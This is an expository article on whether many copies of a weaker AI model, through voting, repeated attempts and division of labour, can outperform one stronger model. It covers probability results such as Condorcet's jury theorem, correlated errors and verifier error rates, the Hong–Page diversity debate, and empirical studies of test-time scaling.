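Of the 108 groups, 32 were made up of identical copies of one model. These are the most useful for comparing the number of copies with the ability of the model. The scores below are for groups that answered and then revised their answers once. They are scaled so that the average of all 108 groups is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

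| Model | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 53 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 75 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 74 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 107 | 110 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 112 | 114 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 117 | 120 |

Adding two copies of a model raised scores by about four points on average. Three copies of the best model scored 64 points more than three copies of the worst. Five copies of a model beat three copies of the next model up in only two of seven cases, and in both cases the two models had similar scores. A second revision changed the scores by less than five points.

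These comparisons don't use equal amounts of computation, but one comes fairly close. The numbers in the Qwen names give the models' weights in billions, so five copies of the 32B model have 160 billion weights in total and three copies of the 72B model have 216 billion. The five smaller copies therefore needed roughly three-quarters as much computation, ignoring differences in how much text each group read and wrote, and scored three points lower. These data can't show whether a few more copies would have closed this small gap.

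Zhou and colleagues nevertheless concluded that collaboration matters more than individual ability. In their statistical model, one measure of collaboration, skill congruence, accounted for more than half of the predictive power, while the members' average ability accounted for 37% and group size for less than 5%. Skill congruence is high when the more capable agents have more links to other agents, and so more influence on the group's answers.

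This is evidence that organisation helps a group use a strong member well, but it is little evidence that organisation can make up for not having one. Skill congruence can't be calculated for a group of identical copies, because no member is stronger than another. Yet these groups had the widest range of scores, and almost all of that range came from the choice of model.

Organisation did make a large difference in mixed groups. Zhou and colleagues linked four different models to a fifth in the centre. The group scored between 87 and 108 depending on which model was in the centre, and did best when it was the strongest, Qwen2.5 32B. When all five were linked to each other, they scored 97. But three copies of Qwen2.5 32B did better than any of these mixed groups, scoring 112. The computation was probably similar, since the five mixed models have about 95 billion weights in total and the three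 copies have 96 billion.

Larger groups could behave differently, since none of Zhou's had more than eight agents. *Superminds Test* (2026) argues for measuring the collective intelligence of whole agent societies with structured tasks, rather than judging it from how much the agents interact. To separate c from the model's ability, researchers could build many groups from a single model, organise each one differently, and test them all on the same varied tasks. If the same forms of organisation did best on every task, the model's ability could not explain their advantage.

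## When does the mathematics favour numbers over ability?

Zhou's groups were small, so the results don't show what a hundred or a thousand copies could do. Probability theory gives an answer for any number of copies, given assumptions about how often each copy succeeds and how often the copies fail together. The calculations are short, and most of the disagreement is about which assumptions fit real models.

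### Votes with independent errors

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the oldest of these results, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority vote of a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

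Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. In general, the majority of three voters with accuracy *p* is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. It takes 17 such voters to match one who is right 80% of the time, and 41 to match one who is right 90% of the time.

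If the 60% voter and the 80% voter were models with a tenfold price gap, like Ergo and Opus 5.5, a buyer could get ten votes from the weaker model for the price of one from the stronger. Ten votes, with ties settled by a coin toss, are right 73% of the time, so the stronger model would be the better purchase. The buyer can do slightly better by counting votes as they arrive and stopping when one answer leads by four. This rule is right 83.5% of the time but takes 13 votes on average, which still costs more than one vote from the stronger model.

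The number of voters needed rises steeply as each voter gets closer to guessing, roughly quadrupling each time the voter's margin over 50% halves. For a majority vote to be right 80% of the time, it needs about 70 voters who are each right 55% of the time, or nearly 1,800 who are each right 51% of the time. If each voter is right less than 50% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. For example, a majority vote among 17 voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 20% of the time.

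Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, looked at the theorem from the position of someone who sees the votes but doesn't know the answer. They calculated that when 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right. Two such advisers who agree have the same chance, because only the margin matters. By the same reasoning, if 17 voters with 60% accuracy split 9 to 8, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

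Disagreement is also normal in a good panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet Sasahara and colleagues found that at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. If a panel agrees much more often than expected from its members' accuracy, the questions may be easy, or the members may be making the same mistakes.

### Votes when copies share their mistakes

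Voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces correlated votes to common causes, such as misleading evidence that every juror has heard. Copies of one model have far more in common than jurors do, because they have the same weights and usually the same instructions and documents.

A model's average accuracy can therefore be a bad guide to how well its copies vote. The table compares three imaginary models that are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The first, the steady model, has a 60% chance of being right on every question. The second has a 70% chance on four-fifths of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The third has a 90% chance on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half.

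| Number of votes | Steady 60% | 70% on most, 20% on the rest | 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 68.1% | 57.7% |
| 17 | 80.1% | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% | 50% |

A very large vote settles on whichever answer a single copy gives more often, so it is right on exactly the questions that one copy usually gets right. For the model in the last column, voting removes the occasional mistakes on the easy half but also removes a larger number of occasional successes on the hard half. *Jury Theorems* treats the idea of an infallible crowd as untenable because adding voters can't correct evidence that misleads most of them.

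Statisticians often express the effect of correlation as an effective number of independent voters. If the errors of *n* voters have a correlation of *r*, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a million voters are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured this for trading predictions by three models from different developers: Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their correlation was 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. The actual vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges provided only two effective votes. The comparison accounted for some items being harder for every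 judge, so shared difficulty alone can't explain why the judges fell short of an independent panel.

The effective number can still make a vote look better than it is. For the model in the last column of the table, the correlation between copies is 0.375, which corresponds to at most 2.7 effective voters. Two or three independent voters would do no harm and might help a little, but this model's vote becomes less accurate as more copies take part. The effective number measures only how much the votes repeat one another, so a buyer also needs to know whether the repeated answer is right.

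Changing the voting rule can reduce the damage when one kind of error is more harmful than another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose how many votes a committee should require before accepting a claim. If accepting a false claim is especially harmful, for example, a committee might need more than a bare majority. But when errors are positively correlated, a committee of any size will still make some mistakes.

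### Repeated attempts

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

That last figure is coverage, which means little on a multiple-choice test. If every question has four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random will be right 98.7% of the time. Coverage is more informative when a right answer is hard to guess, as with a working program or a mathematical proof.

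If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. With a perfect verifier to pick out the successes, repeated attempts greatly improve the results of a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt.

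By the same formula, one attempt by a model that succeeds half the time is worth about 34 attempts by a model that succeeds 2% of the time, and this ratio holds however many attempts the stronger model makes. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per attempt, then for the price of one attempt by the stronger model it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with the stronger model's 50%. If it costs a fiftieth as much, its chance rises to 64%.

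All this assumes that the 2% applies to every problem. Another model might succeed 10% of the time on a fifth of the problems and never on the others, which also averages 2%. A hundred attempts would solve nearly all of that fifth, so coverage would be 20% instead of 87%, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Experimenters can't distinguish the two models with a single attempt at each problem, so they have to make many.

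### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose a verifier passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the 2% solver produces two right answers on average, and about five of its 98 wrong answers also pass. A user who takes the first answer that passes is therefore right only 29% of the time. The 50% solver produces 50 right answers on average, and two or three of its 50 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right 95% of the time.

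More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't improve either figure. With 100 attempts from the 2% solver, the user will almost certainly get an accepted answer, but it will probably be wrong. A single unchecked attempt from the 50% solver is a better choice. Without the false passes, the 100 attempts would have produced a right answer 87% of the time.

The weaker a model is, the stricter its verifier has to be. For 95% of the 2% solver's accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one in 1,000 wrong answers. Two separate checks that each pass 5% of wrong answers would make 89% of accepted answers right, if their mistakes were unrelated. Repeating the same check would not help. For example, software tests that never try a negative number will pass a program that fails only on negative numbers, however often someone runs them.

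A user can sometimes combine checking with voting. If the wrong answers that pass the check are all different, an answer that two copies reached separately is probably right. A hundred attempts by the 2% solver include at least two right answers 60% of the time. Like any vote, this works only for answers that are easy to compare. Voting is unnecessary for formal proofs, because the programs that check them are close to perfect.

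### Voting at every step

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If any mistake ruins the result, a copy that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

Now suppose three copies do each step and the majority answer becomes the starting point for the next. Each step is then right 99.97% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 97% of the time. Running three copies triples the computation, but it cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 34, which a stronger model working alone would have to match to do as well.

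The same 300 steps could instead make up three complete attempts at the job. A perfect verifier choosing among them would find a correct one 75% of the time. If the user needed two of the three to agree on the right result, the success rate would fall to 30%, because each full attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. Voting at every step does better because it removes mistakes before they can spoil later work.

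The advantage of voting grows with the length of the job. Over 1,000 steps, a single copy almost never succeeds, while a three-way vote at each step succeeds 74% of the time and a five-way vote 99%. But the steps have to be easy. If a copy gets each step right only 60% of the time, a three-way vote raises that to 65%, and even a ten-step job will nearly always fail.

The method also requires a task that can be split into steps. At each step, all three copies need to start from the same point, do the same small piece of work and produce answers that a program can compare. Long multiplication meets these conditions, since each digit has one right value and depends only on a few earlier ones. Software design usually doesn't, because three copies might propose three workable ways to store the data, leaving no majority, and a program that mixed parts of all three would break. A poor design choice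 may also cause no trouble until much later, so nobody can identify the wrong vote when it happens.

Shared mistakes are especially harmful in jobs with many steps. A model that averages 99% per step may make rare random slips, which voting removes, or it may handle 99 of 100 kinds of step perfectly and always get the other kind wrong. If the job includes that kind of step, every copy will fail there.

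### Work that has to happen in order

Voting and repeated attempts improve the chance of a right answer. Dividing a job among copies makes it faster. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit on that speed-up. If a fraction *s* of the work must be done in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the speed-up is 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a job would take one agent 100 hours, and ten of those hours can't be split among agents, then ten agents would finish in 19 hours, 100 agents in 10.9 hours and 1,000 agents in just under 10.1 hours. No number of agents can finish in less than ten hours, so the speed-up never exceeds tenfold. A single agent that worked 11 times as fast would finish sooner than any number of them. This supports Grace's view that one fast mind has advantages over many slow ones.

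John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If planning a literature review takes one hour and reading takes nine, 100 agents could spend the nine hours reading 100 times as many papers. They would do 901 hours' worth of work in ten hours, a speed-up of 90. This is compatible with Amdahl's law, which applies when a buyer wants a fixed job done sooner rather than more work done by the same deadline.

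Both laws leave out the time agents spend informing each other or repairing parts that don't fit, so tests on AI teams may show smaller gains. They also leave out ability. If the undivided tenth of the job is the hard part, such as finding the central idea of a proof, a group of copies that can't do it will never finish the job. A buyer could give that tenth to a stronger model and leave the rest to cheap copies.

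### Can different methods make up for less ability?

So far, all the copies have been interchangeable. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team of people or programs with different methods can beat a team of the best individuals. Scholars have since cited their work to support diverse hiring and to defend democracy over rule by experts.

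Much of the evidence comes from a computer simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random score. The aim is to find a point with a high score. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5. It checks the point four places ahead and moves there if the score is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the cycle until no step helps. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and they continue until none of them can find a higher score.

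*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles. Teams of nine random solvers averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best, and won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers were too alike. On one circle, for example, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their three step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

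Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and running the same solver twice achieves nothing more than running it once.
- Every solver, including the best, sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
- Whenever the group is short of the best solution, some solver can improve on what it has.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

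*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that satisfies all of them. It has four possible solutions, A to D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Each solver starts from one solution and either improves it or leaves it alone.

| Starting solution | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | B | A | B |
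| B (50 points) | B | C | B |
| C (75 points) | D | C | C |
| D (100 points) | D | D | D |
| Average points | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at B, and so do a million copies of it. Solver 2 can move from B to C, and Solver 1 can then move from C to D, so the two together always reach 100 points. Solvers 2 and 3 together never do worse than C and average 81.25 points, more than any number of copies of Solver 1. Romaniega's claim that no group can beat Solver 1 without including it is therefore wrong when groups are judged by average points.

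The theorem itself involves two random draws from an unlimited supply of copies. If both draws are large enough, the random team will contain every kind of solver, while the team of "the best" will contain only copies of a single solver. The random team then always finds the best solution, while the team of "the best" sometimes doesn't.

### Thompson's objections and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions are equally good, and solvers can move back and forth between them without ever reaching the best one. Ruling out ties fixes this problem, but she argued that the corrected theorem merely restates its assumptions, which already guarantee that all the solvers together always find the best solution and that copies of the best solver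 sometimes fail.

Thompson also objected to Page's use of the theorem, in a later book, to advise on choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants. In her illustration, a random team of 50 is drawn from six kinds of solver. The rival team is the best 50 of 10,000 random draws from the same six kinds, so it consists of copies of the best solver, but an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant. The theorem also doesn't cover teams that contain only some of the available kinds, which is the usual situation in hiring.

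She attributed the simulation's result to random methods often beating fixed ones. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She reasoned that they should have done better if diversity were the cause.

Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) dismissed most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and accused her of failing to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but saw value in her discussion of randomness. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) disputed her point about randomness too, and traced the disagreement to how people measure diversity.

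The measure matters because Hong and Page compared solvers position by position, which makes the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 completely different even though they contain the same step lengths. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams whose members had as many different step lengths as possible between them. These non-random teams beat the random ones by a clear margin. That is good evidence against Thompson's explanation of the simulation, but it doesn't answer her complaint that the theorem is trivial.

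Grim and his co-authors also found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a random circle, a solver that does well is just lucky, because its success doesn't predict how it will do on the next circle. They therefore made the circles smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar scores and good solvers could do well repeatedly. Once the randomly scored points were more than about four places apart on average, teams of the best solvers scored slightly higher than random teams (0.760 to 0.756 in one comparison). Random teams did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

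These are small differences in an artificial problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a plausible reason why diversity might win. Different searchers search in different directions, so they are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while experts tend to search alike unless the problem is very irregular.

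### What the theorem implies for identical copies

Taken literally, the theorem rules out any benefit from identical copies, because it assumes that a second copy can never improve on the first one's work. Thompson pointed out that ten copies of an algorithm sent to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. Romaniega imagined creating either one or 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, 99 of the 100 copies would be useless. Romaniega considers it more realistic that the copies would divide the work, or that one could continue where another had stopped. If copies can do either, the theorem no longer guarantees that a diverse team wins.

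Copies of a language model are closer to Romaniega's version than to Hong and Page's. A lead agent can assign each copy a different wall. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same instructions can take different paths. If Solver 1 had a 1% chance of moving from B to C, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies made the move, and enough copies would almost always succeed. A team with Solver 2 would still succeed in far fewer attempts. If Solver 1 had no chance of making the move, the original result would stand, and only a different solver could help.

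Hong and Page's theorem compares a mixed team with copies of the best solver. Under its assumptions, a million copies of a weaker solver perform exactly as well as one, so the theorem doesn't support replacing a strong model with copies of a weak one. At most, it is a reason to mix models with different weaknesses.

### When numbers win

Many copies of a weaker model can beat a stronger one if each attempt has some chance of success, the copies make different errors, answers can be checked easily and reliably, and the work can be divided. Few jobs need all of these conditions. Voting can work without a verifier if the right answer is the most common one. A good verifier can make a 2% success rate useful, but it can't help if the model never succeeds. Dividing the work matters most when the job is too long for one copy or the deadline is short.

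A buyer can estimate most of this by running the weaker model 20 times on each of a few dozen problems with known answers. The share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one shows roughly how well a large vote would do. The share of wrong answers that pass the verifier shows how far to trust an answer it accepts. Problems that the model never solves are harder to interpret. A model with a 14% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time, but would almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the buyer would need about 300 failures in a row.

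## Can repeated attempts and voting lift a weak model above a strong one?

Since early 2024, researchers have compared many copies of a weaker model with a stronger one, mostly on mathematics and programming problems with known answers. The copies don't see one another's work. They have often outperformed the stronger model, but in many cases they used several times as much computation, and the stronger model usually had only one attempt.

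### The first results, from 2024

The models in the 2024 experiments are long out of date, but later work has mostly refined the findings. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question 40 times and took the most common answer. For programming tasks, they chose the program whose text was most similar to all the others. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion weights.

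| Test | 13B, one answer | 13B, 40 votes | 70B, one answer | 70B, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 35 | 59 | 54 | 74 |
| Competition mathematics | 3 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Tracking a chess position | 14 | 18 | 12 | 13 |
| General knowledge | 42 | 51 | 55 | 60 |
| Programming | 14 | 18 | 24 | 33 |

With 40 votes, the smaller model beat a single answer from the larger one on three of the five tests, although it already led on chess before voting. On school mathematics, it caught up after about 15 votes. If the answers were similar in length, 15 votes from the smaller model took nearly three times as much computation as one answer from the larger, and 40 votes took more than seven times as much. Voting also helped the larger model, and when both had 40 votes, the smaller one led only on chess.

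The gains from voting grew with problem difficulty up to a point and then shrank, according to The Decoder's *More Agents Is All You Need*.

Tests can replace votes when the answer is a program. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap open-weight model, up to 250 attempts at each of 300 real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% on the first attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%.

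They also compared prices, using the same agent software for every model:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Cost per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 3.6 cents | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 13 cents | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 17 cents | 26.7% |

The weaker model clearly wins this comparison, at less than a third of the price. The 250 attempts, however, cost $1.80 per bug, more than ten times as much as one attempt by Claude.

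If each of DeepSeek's attempts had had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, five attempts per bug would have fixed 58% of them. It actually took about 250 attempts to get that far, because some bugs were easy for it and others were nearly impossible.

Brown and colleagues counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, but a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, the benefit of extra attempts nearly disappeared. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems that a small Llama 3 model solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best of the researchers' methods for choosing an answer, which included voting and using a second model to score the attempts, only improved from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

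### Counting the cost of training

The budgets so far have covered only the cost of running the models. A developer deciding how large a model to train must also pay for training, and a smaller model costs less to train, which leaves more money for running it.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition mathematics problems. The larger model gave one answer to each problem. The smaller model could use all the computation saved in training and running it, either to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a second model that scored each step.

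How much computation the smaller model can use per question depends on how much the developer expects to use the model. By their formula, if the model will write about a sixth as much text as it read in training, the smaller one can use roughly 260 times the computation of a single answer on each question. If the model will write 22 times as much text as it read, the smaller one can use only 16 times the computation of a single answer.

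The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, especially when the developer expected light use. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra computation helped the smaller one very little, and it often did better under heavy use. A customer who pays by the token is closest to the heavy-use case, because the seller has already trained both models.

The comparison favours the smaller model in some ways. Snell and colleagues trained it specifically to revise answers and chose the best method for each level of difficulty. To sort the questions by difficulty, they ran it 2,048 times on each one, and they did not count those runs in the compute budget.

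*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a later and seemingly even more dramatic result, in which a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of competition problems. It used a search method chosen to suit the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the question. But the scoring model brings ability of its own, so the small model didn't win through repeated attempts alone. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no single method was best everywhere, so buyers have no one recipe they can simply copy.

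### Tests that let bugs through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, checked how often programs that pass their tests are correct. They used two collections of short programming tasks, each with an ordinary set of tests and a much more thorough one. The ordinary tests served as the verifier, and the researchers checked the accepted programs against the thorough ones.

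One task, for instance, was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained no decimals.

The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempt, and more attempts can't close that gap. Stroebl and colleagues suspect the pattern arises because weaker models understand the tasks less well. That may be so, but weaker models also write more wrong programs, so the previous section's arithmetic predicts the same pattern even if every wrong program is equally likely to be accepted.

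They also calculated the best number of attempts if a program with a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a working program does good. For all four models they tested this way, it was five or fewer, even if attempts were free. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and a program that passes the tests on the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong.

These were small tasks with tests written by people, and better tests would raise the ceiling.

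### Mixing different models

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so combining different models seems an obvious improvement. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) passed the answers of several open models to further models, which combined them. The mixture scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. In this test, an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests with reference answers.

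*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible. It compared a mixture of one answer from each of six models with a version that used six answers from the strongest of them. The mixture scored 59.1% and the single-model version 65.7%. With only one answer, the strongest model scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%, so the mixture gained variety by including worse answers.

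The same researchers then took three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Six answers from the right specialist, combined by the general-knowledge model, beat all 13 mixtures they tried. Yet these seven model runs improved little on a single answer from that specialist. The score rose from 66.2% to 69.0% on general knowledge and from 49.5% to 50.8% on code, but fell from 69.6% to 68.4% on mathematics. A buyer would also have to know which specialist to use, which is harder when the work is varied.

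Mixing models works better when they are about equally good. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed ModelSwitch, a method that asks one model the same question several times and brings in a second only if the first gives inconsistent answers. With seven answers, two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 69% on a mathematics test, about the same as the 68.7% Llama 3.1 70B scored with one. Seven answers from models of that size take slightly less computation than one from the 70B model, if the answers are equally long, so this is one of the few comparisons on a nearly matched budget.

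The SWE-bench team (2025), which maintains a well-known programming benchmark, tested mixtures of models on 50 software tasks, with the agent switching between models as it worked. GPT-5 solved 32 tasks alone and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 33, while together they solved 39. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 29 alone, lowered the total to 33. GPT-5 mini solved 32 alone but only 20 when paired with the much weaker GPT-5 nano. With so few tasks, the gain from combining GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could be luck, but GPT-5 mini's drop from 32 to 20 is large enough to take seriously.

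Variety is most useful for numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to guess people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs. For the two weight tasks, they also asked each model 75 times per photograph, at five settings of randomness.

The extra randomness brought no significant benefit. Taking the middle guess from the three different models worked better. On average, it beat 68% of individual guesses, close to the 65% that an earlier study found for human crowds. In one example, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the middle guess was closer than a typical one. Asking the same model again mostly repeats its bias. But beating 68% of these three models' guesses is a modest result, and the experiment didn't include a stronger model from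 outside the group.

### How often models make the same mistake

Different models, even from different developers, tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where questions had four options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

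A vote is much less reliable when models tend to choose the same wrong answer. Suppose five models vote on a four-option question, two choose the right answer, and a coin toss settles ties. If the other three choose at random among the wrong options, the right answer wins 56% of the time. If each pair of those three agrees 60% of the time, it wins only 30% to 40% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on errors only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. Most of the agreement therefore extended across companies.

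More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. Some of this may come from faulty questions, where good models agree on a correct answer that the test marks wrong. But if the trend is real, replacing every model on a panel with a better one will improve accuracy but reduce some of the benefit of voting.

### Several small models or one large one

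Voting combines finished answers, but an operator can also combine models token by token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an ensemble averages these probabilities across several separately trained models. The ensemble predicts text better than its average member does.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) worked out when an ensemble should beat one larger model that has as many weights as the whole ensemble and is trained on the same text, so that both take about the same compute to train and run.

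The answer depends on how quickly the disagreement between members and the error left after averaging shrink as models grow. Each time the models doubled in size, the disagreement that makes averaging useful fell by about 5% to 13%, while the remaining error fell by about 11% to 20%. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of the avoidable error in larger models, and beyond some size several models should predict better than one.

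Most of the ensembles tested hadn't reached that size and still predicted worse than the single larger model, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Some ensembles predicted better than the larger model on specialised text, such as chess games or formal proofs, where their members disagreed more. The claim that ensembles would overtake the larger model on ordinary text is still an extrapolation, and better prediction of the next token doesn't guarantee better work on a long task.

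Identical copies gain nothing from this kind of averaging, because they all assign the same probabilities. Even related models gain much less than models trained separately. Models that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than models trained entirely separately. Someone who downloads one model and trains several variants of it will get a much less varied group than a developer who trains each model from scratch.

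### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success for weaker models comes from voting at every step of a long job. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models of the time for complete solutions, the success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

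Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, has fresh copies of a model vote on each move and the position it leads to, until one answer is ahead by a fixed number of votes. MAKER also discards answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, because a copy that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too. Using MAKER, a relatively small model without special training in reasoning completed the whole puzzle without an error.

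The required lead grows slowly with the length of the job. Suppose a single copy gets 1% of moves wrong and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives about a one in three chance of completing all million moves. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99% and takes slightly more than four votes per move on average.

This result shows that copies of a cheap model can carry out a known procedure with extreme reliability, which is valuable for long routine jobs. It doesn't show that a weak model reasons better than a strong one, because the stronger models had to produce the whole solution in one go. They would presumably also do well with one move at a time and a vote on each. The researchers had also divided the puzzle into steps in advance, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve it. How to find a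 good division automatically remains an open question.

### Which tasks suit the weaker model

With a reliable checker, the weaker model has a good chance of being the cheaper choice, but this depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights using the same amount of computation. On formal proofs, the smaller model always solved more problems in at least one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the larger model was almost always the better choice. Both tasks had automatic checkers, so the difference came from how often the smaller model could produce a right answer.

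If voting is the only way to choose among answers, the weaker model must already be fairly close to the stronger one, though special training can get it there. In *Aviary* (2024), researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B agent on scientific tasks and had copies of it vote. On questions about DNA sequences, it beat an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every number of votes tested. On questions about scientific papers, it couldn't match the Claude agent once that agent also used voting. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* reports that ending a vote once the answers are consistent enough gives similar accuracy with fewer attempts.

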